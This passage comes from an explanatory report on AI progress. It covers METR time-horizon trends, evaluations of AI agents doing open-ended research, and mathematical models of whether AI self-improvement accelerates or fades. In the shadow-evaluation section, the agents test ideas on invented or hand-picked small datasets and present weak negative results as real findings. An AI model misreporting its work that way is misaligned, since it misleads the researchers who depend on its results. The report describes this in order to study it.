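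METR's update of 20 November 2026 found very rapid progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. (Optimization here means pushing a measurable result, such as a program's speed, as far as possible.)

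These results came close to what Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026, which was that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low. The November figure is hard to compare with either number because the tasks were harder, but it doesn't suggest that progress has stalled.

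### How far a time horizon can be trusted

The trend is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model. METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Long tasks are scarce, and so are people to time on them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people is slow and expensive. Having two specialists do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work.

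*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much such errors matter. METR leaves out attempts in which a person failed, and counting them made the horizons 28–47% longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, replacing or changing only some of the tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

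Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and let difficulty vary more freely with length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Thorstad and Ord raised this problem of scale about intelligence, and it also applies when ability is measured in hours.

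The kind of work being measured is a more serious limit. METR's professionals are new to each task, like new employees, so the comparison leaves out most of what people gain by learning on the job, such as the speed of an engineer who already knows the code. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

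The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for AI on their own staff's work with the horizons that the METR trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, Naam calculated internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The horizons implied by the METR trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

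Part of this gap may come from the method. Naam had to infer the METR figures for these models from their scores on a different index. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to bad tasks, since no model could reach it if a quarter of the tasks were impossible. But only large errors could fully explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. A horizon of 27 hours is good evidence that AI can do long, well-specified programming tasks, but not that a company could hand over three days of an employee's ordinary work.

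### Research without an answer key

A fixed score cannot measure whether a researcher chose the right experiment or drew a sensible conclusion from it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent's ability to do both with what they call shadow evaluations. They used two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, which the original authors then reviewed.

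The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began well, proposing lines of research much like those the human authors had followed. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major changes of direction afterwards.

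The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the budget for running the model unspent, so a lack of time or money is unlikely to explain the result.

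Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the question, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one company's model is a less likely explanation.

Other studies have submitted AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know their origin, and some of those papers passed. The AI Scientist-v2 system produced three manuscripts for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons to discount such successes. NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions and found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many cheaply produced papers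 and report only the ones that get in. The method Kirgis and colleagues use avoids both problems but takes days of expert work for each paper.

Companies have since released stronger models than the two in this study, but the newest ones still have trouble with real assignments. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

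AI systems also fail at some tasks that require little taste or originality. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which require finding out why an experiment went wrong. Experienced people could complete them, though they needed hours or days. Debugging is the kind of technical work that AI systems are generally best at, because a bug has a definite cause.

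### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel argues that none of this will hold AI research back for long, because most of that research resembles the part of mathematics that AI has already mastered. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems each with a million-dollar prize.

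These successes came on precise questions that a proof can settle. Patel accepts that AI has contributed much less to new theories, which matter more to mathematicians than most individual theorems do. But an AI company wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model more capable, and a change that works is valuable even if nobody understands why. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past decade and a half. Working through thousands of small ideas in AI research would be worth a great deal, even though working through thousands of minor conjectures would be of limited interest in mathematics.

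Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which researchers published in 2017. Several groups had already seen that a technique called attention could help a network connect distant parts of a text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have combined the existing ideas into the transformer two years earlier. If so, an AI system trained on all the relevant papers and able to work without rest might have found the design sooner.

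*Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an August 2026 essay by Ord that Patel quotes and answers, presents the contrary view. It describes proof as one layer of mathematics, above calculation and symbol manipulation, which machines took over long ago. The higher layers are asking the right questions and opening new fields, as Descartes did when he united geometry with arithmetic.

Ord explains why getting better at proving theorems does not automatically make a machine better at choosing questions. The number of mathematical statements that would fit on a single line of a journal page is greater than the number of particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still not reach most of the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Recognising a good question when shown one would not be enough, because the machine would still have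 too many to look through. It has to find good questions while ignoring almost everything else, as human mathematicians somehow do. Ord adds that this skill has no good benchmarks, and so no obvious reward with which to train it.

He also tries to measure how much of the work is in asking the question. If a theorem takes 100 bits of information to state, asking whether it is true supplies 99 of them, and the answer supplies the last. The calculation shows how much information a good question contains, but it is a weak guide to effort, because finding the last bit can take mathematicians centuries.

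Ord says there is very little evidence either way about whether AI can ask powerful questions, and allows that the ability might arrive very quickly. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks proof alone achieves little, but it does not show that AI research can do without good questions, because people had chosen the Millennium problems and stated them precisely long before any AI system tried them.

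The transformer example does not settle the matter either. If all the pieces were available two years earlier, the delay may have come from a shortage of people with enough time and breadth of reading, both of which AI can supply. Or the hard part may have been seeing which of many possible combinations deserved a serious attempt, which is closer to Ord's skill of finding the right question. The shadow evaluations give Patel some support, since the agents thought of much the same approaches as the human authors once they had the question. But the agents then struggled to design a fair test and recognise a dead end. Neither Patel's analogy nor Ord's essay deals with that kind of judgement.

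Progress has so far been fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found a speed-up in AI capabilities on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Much of AI development also has measurable results, such as how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard, and Patel's analogy is strongest there. But these results are harder to obtain than a verdict on a proof, which stands once a computer has checked it. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes chips and time.

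## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

When a company uses its AI systems to build their successors, each round makes the AI researchers better or more numerous, which speeds up the work. Each round also uses up some of the easier improvements, which slows it down. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. A fairly simple equation shows where the two effects balance.

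### One equation, three outcomes

Let *A* be the capability of an AI system, or its efficiency, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute. Let d*A*/d*t* be the speed at which *A* grows. The usual starting point is

d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*^*p*

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how strongly the present level of *A* feeds into further progress. (Ord writes this exponent as *r*, a letter that other researchers use for a different quantity, the returns to research effort.)

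When *A* doubles, the speed of progress is 2^*p* times what it was. But the next doubling also has twice as far to go, so it takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the last one. There are three possibilities:

- If *p* equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, as with money at a fixed rate of interest.
- If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth continues, but the percentage gained each year keeps falling.
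- If *p* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor. The times then add up to a finite total, so *A* passes every level before a fixed date. This is a finite-time singularity.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. At *p* = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. The infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. At *p* = 1.1, the factor is 0.93 and the total is about 15 years. At *p* = 0.9, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, and the total has no limit.

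| *p* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years | after 41 months |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years | never |

Ten doublings multiply *A* by about a thousand. At *p* = 1.5 they take almost 40 of the 41 months, and all further growth happens in the last six weeks. Exponents of 1.1 and 0.9 lead to completely different long-run outcomes, but the time taken by the second doubling differs by less than two months. Ord warns that real measurements of AI progress are too rough to tell such cases apart. If the true exponent is near 1, early data will not show whether it is above or below 1.

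### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models of AI self-improvement derive the exponent from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ·*L*^λ·*A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two letters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

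The first, λ, concerns duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some try the same ideas, and all spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the technology's percentage growth rate falls as it improves. At β = 0.5, each doubling of the technology cuts that rate by 29%. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

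AI could change this, because better software can itself add researchers. Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and let *A* be their efficiency. If *C* is the compute available for running them, the amount of AI labour is *L* = *C*·*A*. Doubling the efficiency of the software allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ·(*C*·*A*)^λ·*A*^(1 − β) = δ·*C*^λ·*A*^(1 + λ − β)

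If the stock of chips is fixed, δ·*C*^λ is a constant and can be called *k*. The result is the equation from the start of this section, with

*p* = 1 + λ − β

The extra AI researchers add λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β. So *p* is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

Researchers usually express the same condition through the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this ratio to a 2020 study of research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that if research effort grows by *g*% a year, software improves by *r* times *g*% a year. When both grow at steady rates, the boost from extra research effort, which is λ times the growth rate of effort, must cancel the drag from harder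 ideas, which is β times the growth rate of software. Software therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research effort.

*r* and *p* cross 1 together because λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is above β. Specifically, *p* = 1 + β(*r* − 1). This matches the growth condition that Tadepalli (2026) derives from Jones's equation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Estimates of *r* for AI research fall on both sides of 1.

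*r* determines whether the loop accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and *p* is 1.2. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, *r* is still 1.5 but *p* is 1.3. If the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases, the first loop blows up after 7.7 years and the second after 5.3.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and at that rate infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. The dividing line is a factor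 of exactly two, where every doubling takes 2 months.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns like those Thorstad describes do not by themselves rule out acceleration.

A loop that fades can still start fast. Eth and Davidson consider a loop with *r* = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about thirty times better in under a year before progress slows to a more ordinary pace.

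### What a single exponent leaves out

The step *L* = *C*·*A* treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Eth and Davidson partly avoid the problem by widening the definition of *A*. They count a capability improvement as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the equation simple but combines two different kinds of progress in one number. Tadepalli separates them by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for the first group, and greater capability moves tasks from the second group into the first.

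Sustained acceleration requires gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their share of the work more efficiently, but progress is limited by how fast people do theirs. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and growth keeps accelerating only if the smaller of the two is above 1. In this model, an explosion is possible even though AI never takes over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

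In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell questions whether λ, the other part of the exponent, is constant. A constant λ implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times. How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up the work and combining the results.

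If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result, an explosion, still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell thinks automation could greatly increase how many researchers can work together, because copies of one model share knowledge so easily, but a one-time increase doesn't remove the limit on that number. So an *r* above 1 measured on human research teams is weaker evidence for an explosion than it seems, because it comes from a period when researchers were scarce and this limit mattered less. An *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model.

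But fixed inputs are a strict condition, because if better AI also led to more or better chips, *C* would rise along with *A*. Suppose each 1% increase in *A* brought a 0.25% increase in *C*. AI labour would then grow as *A*^1.25, and the condition for acceleration would change from λ > β to 1.25λ > β. A software loop with an *r* of 0.9, which would fade on its own, would accelerate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the general case, in which several fields of research feed each other and economic growth pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

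### Solomonoff, Moravec and the speed of computers

The first models of this kind were about computers getting cheaper and faster. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. He then added artificial computer scientists to the model. When they equalled the human ones in number, costs would halve every two years, and the savings would buy still more artificial scientists.

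Solomonoff's equations reach infinity at a date that depends on spending. If a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, AI capacity equal to the whole human community, the date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than the money. Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen, and wrote that infinities in science usually show where equations break down. He thought a hundredfold increase in the scientific community was very likely within the 11 years of the one-tenth budget case.

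*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents a simpler version of the model. Once AI does the chip research, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on, and the series ends after 4 years. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, this is the case *p* = 2, with λ = 1 and β = 0. This case greatly overstates the speedup because it assumes no duplicated effort and no increase in difficulty, although chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep improving chips at the same pace.

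In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how optimistic the assumptions must be to produce a singularity. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. Under this assumption, growth is exponential if people do the research at a steady pace, but there is a singularity if computers do it, alone or with people. Moravec then decided that the assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that growth is only exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but that the singularity returns if it rises as the square of knowledge.

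The blow-up comes later as the exponent falls toward 1, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (*n* + 1)/*n* and found that the blow-up comes at time *n* when *A* and *k* both start at 1. An exponent of 1.5 gives a blow-up at time 2, 1.1 at time 10, and 1.01 at time 100.

Moravec also found growth that fits none of the three regimes. If d*A*/d*t* = *A*·(1 + log *A*), *A* grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The number of digits needed to write *A* down grows exponentially. Ord reports that Kurzweil considered this type of equation more plausible than one with an exponent above 1, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Such growth could arise if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community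 grew. But it occurs only in a narrow band between exponential growth and a singularity, so a little extra duplication or difficulty would push a real system out of it.

### Why the length of each loop matters

All these equations treat progress as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next one, but real feedback happens in steps. Ord compares it to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the howl gets louder about every tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to travel. In AI development the steps can last months or years, and Ord shows that accounting for them removes most of the singularities.

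Ord's model keeps track of two things for each trip round the loop, how much *A* increases and how long the trip takes. The second is the generation time. *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the loops, added together, come to a finite total.
2. The gains of all the loops, added together, exceed every finite amount.

Without the first condition, only a finite number of loops finish before any given date, and each adds a finite gain, so *A* is still finite on that date. Without the second, *A* never gets past some fixed level, however many loops there are. If both hold, infinitely many loops finish within a limited time, and *A* grows past every level in that time.

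Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher Zeno's puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time. The condition is stricter than it sounds. The table shows four cases in which *A* starts at 1 and the first loop takes three months.

| Time per loop | Gain per loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | *A* grows 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 8-fold, and so on | About 69 billion after two years, but finite at every date |
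| 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 months (3 divided by the number of the loop) | The same | Finite at every date, with 30 loops in the first year and 1,673 in the first two |
| 3, 1.5, 0.75 months (halving each time) | *A* increases by 1 | Passes every level within 6 months |
| 3, 1.5, 0.75 months (halving each time) | *A* increases by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 | Never gets beyond 3 |

The second case produces no singularity, even though the generation time shrinks towards zero and the gains are enormous, because the loops do not get shorter fast enough. The third case does produce a singularity, even though the gains never increase. A singularity therefore depends far more on shortening the loop than on getting more out of each round.

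Solomonoff's series passes this test because faster chips make the AI researchers faster, so the loop keeps getting shorter. The earlier example with *p* = 1.5 fails it if a loop takes at least three months. At most 13 loops fit into the 41 months before the supposed blow-up, and *A* would still be finite when they ended. Eth and Davidson allow for AI systems that shorten their own training, but expect physical limits to stop the acceleration eventually.

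*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a related limit with a different model, in which a gain in AI capability helps research only after a delay. It defines a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, that compares how much a gain raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. When this number is above 1, the effect of a gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If λ and β are constant and AI does all the research, the number is λ/β, the same as *r*.

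In Burtsev's model, more researchers or chips can speed up the work within a cycle, but the effect of a gain is still multiplied by at most the reproduction number each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect needs at least ten months to double, however much the company spends. Burtsev also shows that several companies can sustain a loop that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose each of two companies gets 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.6 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The combined number is 1.2, above the threshold. This resembles Hanson's picture of progress spread across an economy, and it shows that such progress can accelerate too.

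Under both models, an explosion is hard to recognise from a chart. Heavy spending can produce fast progress while the reproduction number is below 1, and a loop with a number only slightly above 1 can look ordinary at first. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the third. This pattern would not lead to a singularity if it continued, because the growth rate would only rise steadily, but it could easily be mistaken for the start of one. Returns measured over a few years are some evidence about what comes next, but they cannot settle whether there will be a singularity, because that depends on the whole future of the curve. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times.

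The theorem is only modestly reassuring, since the first row of the table reaches 69 billion in two years even though its loop never gets shorter. A minimum generation time limits the speed of progress only if the gain from each loop is also limited.

### Ceilings and the end of an explosion

None of the equations so far has a ceiling. Even at *p* = 0.9, *A* eventually passes every level. Ord attributes this to the power laws in the standard models, in which each improvement gets harder but never becomes impossible. Adding a term that grows along with *A* gives a more realistic ending. In the equation

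d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A* − *k*·*A*²/*K*

the second term is negligible while *A* is small, so growth looks exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The result is an S-shaped curve called a logistic. Faster-than-exponential growth can level off in a similar way.

Several things could limit how far a self-improvement loop goes. There is some best possible algorithm for any given stock of chips, and the best neural network may fall well short of it. Training data leave out much that people know but never write down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The first self-improving systems might also stall well below all of these limits because of some weakness in their design. Ord thinks an explosion need not continue until it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though writers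 often assume it would, and different explosions might stop at different levels.

In Burtsev's model, progress within one approach to AI gets harder without limit as the approach nears its best possible result, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A major scientific advance could then open a new approach with a higher ceiling and restart the process.

Human population shows how such growth can end. For most of history, more people meant more farmers and more people to think of better farming methods, so the food supply more than doubled when the population doubled. Ord recounts that the economist Michael Kremer found the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years, which corresponds to *p* = 2. The 1960 model that Thorstad cites extended a curve of this kind, but growth slowed long before the Earth ran out of room, because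 richer people chose to have fewer children. That changed one link in the loop, and the equation failed after describing a very long stretch of history well.

Ord thinks that a minimum generation time is an especially likely limit for AI. A new technology for printing chips takes decades and a better way of training models takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, the improvements probably run out quickly. If the loop cannot get any shorter and each round improves *A* by the same percentage, growth settles into an exponential. An explosion might then have four phases:

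1. People do the research, and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loop gets shorter, so the growth rate rises. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
3. The loop reaches its minimum length, and *A* grows exponentially at a much higher, machine-driven rate.
4. *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each loop improves *A* by 25%. If a loop takes one year, *A* doubles about every three years. Using AI to shorten the loop to one month cuts the doubling time to about three months. The second phase is the transition between these rates and could be quite short. The third could last much longer and account for most of the total gain, although its growth is ordinary exponential growth.

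Ord stresses that progress could become dangerously fast even without a second phase of this kind. A tenfold speed-up could be enough, since safety researchers and governments would have one year to deal with a decade's worth of progress. This speed-up makes *k* ten times larger and leaves *p* unchanged, so even a fading loop could be dangerous. At *p* = 0.9, the ten doublings that took almost 14 years in the first table would take about 17 months.

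## Do improvements in AI get harder to find too quickly?

In many fields, people have kept progress steady only by adding more and more researchers. This is the strongest economic argument against an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research will fade if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers to look for them.

The main evidence comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), whose *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* appeared in its final form in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

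growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This partly adjusts for talent, since weaker researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

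### More researchers for the same growth

Computer chips are their best-known example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at Intel and several dozen other firms rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If it had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have made chips improve 18 times as fast. The estimated fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which firms' spending is counted, and is much larger if only Intel and its rival AMD are included.

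Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern almost everywhere they looked. In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Research productivity also fell at more than 85% of the companies in their sample.

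Cancer research was one of a few exceptions. Its productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas in a field can get easier to find for a while.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, objects to the word "harder" in the study's title. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and going from 32 million to 64 million unsurprisingly takes more researchers than the first doubling did. This criticism is fair, but it does not weaken the argument about AI. Doublings are the right thing to count there because each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

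### Why the chip example also helps the other side

In these cases, all the extra researchers were people. Once AI does all of its own research, better software provides the extra researchers, and progress speeds up if *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1.

Chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so *r* was about 5. Bloom and colleagues' preferred estimate for the US economy corresponds to an *r* of about 0.3. Chips had the weakest diminishing returns of all the cases for which they calculated them. Yet research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips was so strong that research on them grew faster than almost anywhere else, which used up the easier ideas sooner.

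So an 18-fold fall in research productivity does not show that a self-improvement loop would fade. But the figure of 5 is too high for a software loop. Chan and colleagues point out that the spending behind it paid for equipment as well as people, whereas a loop on a fixed stock of chips adds only labour. We can infer little about AI from the low figure for the economy, which averages over industries as different as farming and electronics, so estimates for software have to be based on software data.

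### How to estimate *r* from past progress

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson do this for computer algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. This gives an *r* of 4, though they warn that its assumptions are questionable.

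Researchers usually measure progress in AI by the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score on a test. If the methods of 2025 need a third as much compute as those of 2024 to reach the same score, software has become three times as good by this measure. Researchers approximate research effort with a quantity such as the number of papers published in the field. They then look for the values of λ and β in Jones's equation that fit both records, and *r* is λ divided by β.

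Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used unusually good data on the chess program Stockfish. From 2013 to 2024, its developers recorded its playing strength and the number of tests they ran each day. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in strength into savings in computing time, used the tests to measure research effort, and estimated *r* at 0.83. With their values of λ and β, the exponent *p* is about 0.92, so if a program like this did its own research, its progress would gradually slow.

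Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on. They counted papers in three subfields of AI and compared growth in the number of papers with growth in efficiency. Tadepalli looked mainly at inference efficiency, the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run. He measured research effort by the growth in staff at AI companies.

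| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of new versions | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning | Papers | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly inference | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are 90% intervals for the three estimates based on papers and 95% intervals for the other two. Only one of the five ranges excludes values below 1.

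Eth and Davidson give a higher best guess, from 1 to 4. They start from earlier estimates by the research group Epoch AI, including 1.4 for computer vision, and argue that these leave out much progress. Counting improvements made after the main training run, such as better scaffolding, might double *r*, and counting entirely new capabilities might double it again. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and without them the case for an *r* well above 1 depends mostly on the figure for language models.

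### Ten times faster in about a year and a half

Chan and colleagues work out what such values would mean after full automation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The calculation then runs:

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
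3. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all nine take about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This result depends on several assumptions:

- AI does all of the research.
- λ and β keep their historical values throughout.
- Nothing else holds progress back, including compute, data and the time that training runs take.
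- The effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, even when the gain is a more capable model and not a cheaper one.
- The first doubling takes as long as Chan and colleagues think it does today.

The last assumption is conservative, because it leaves out any immediate jump in the pace of progress when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. Most of the other assumptions favour an explosion.

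The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and blame the data, which cannot determine λ and β separately. They hope that their ratio is more reliable, but the speed depends on the difference between them. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

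### Growth in compute

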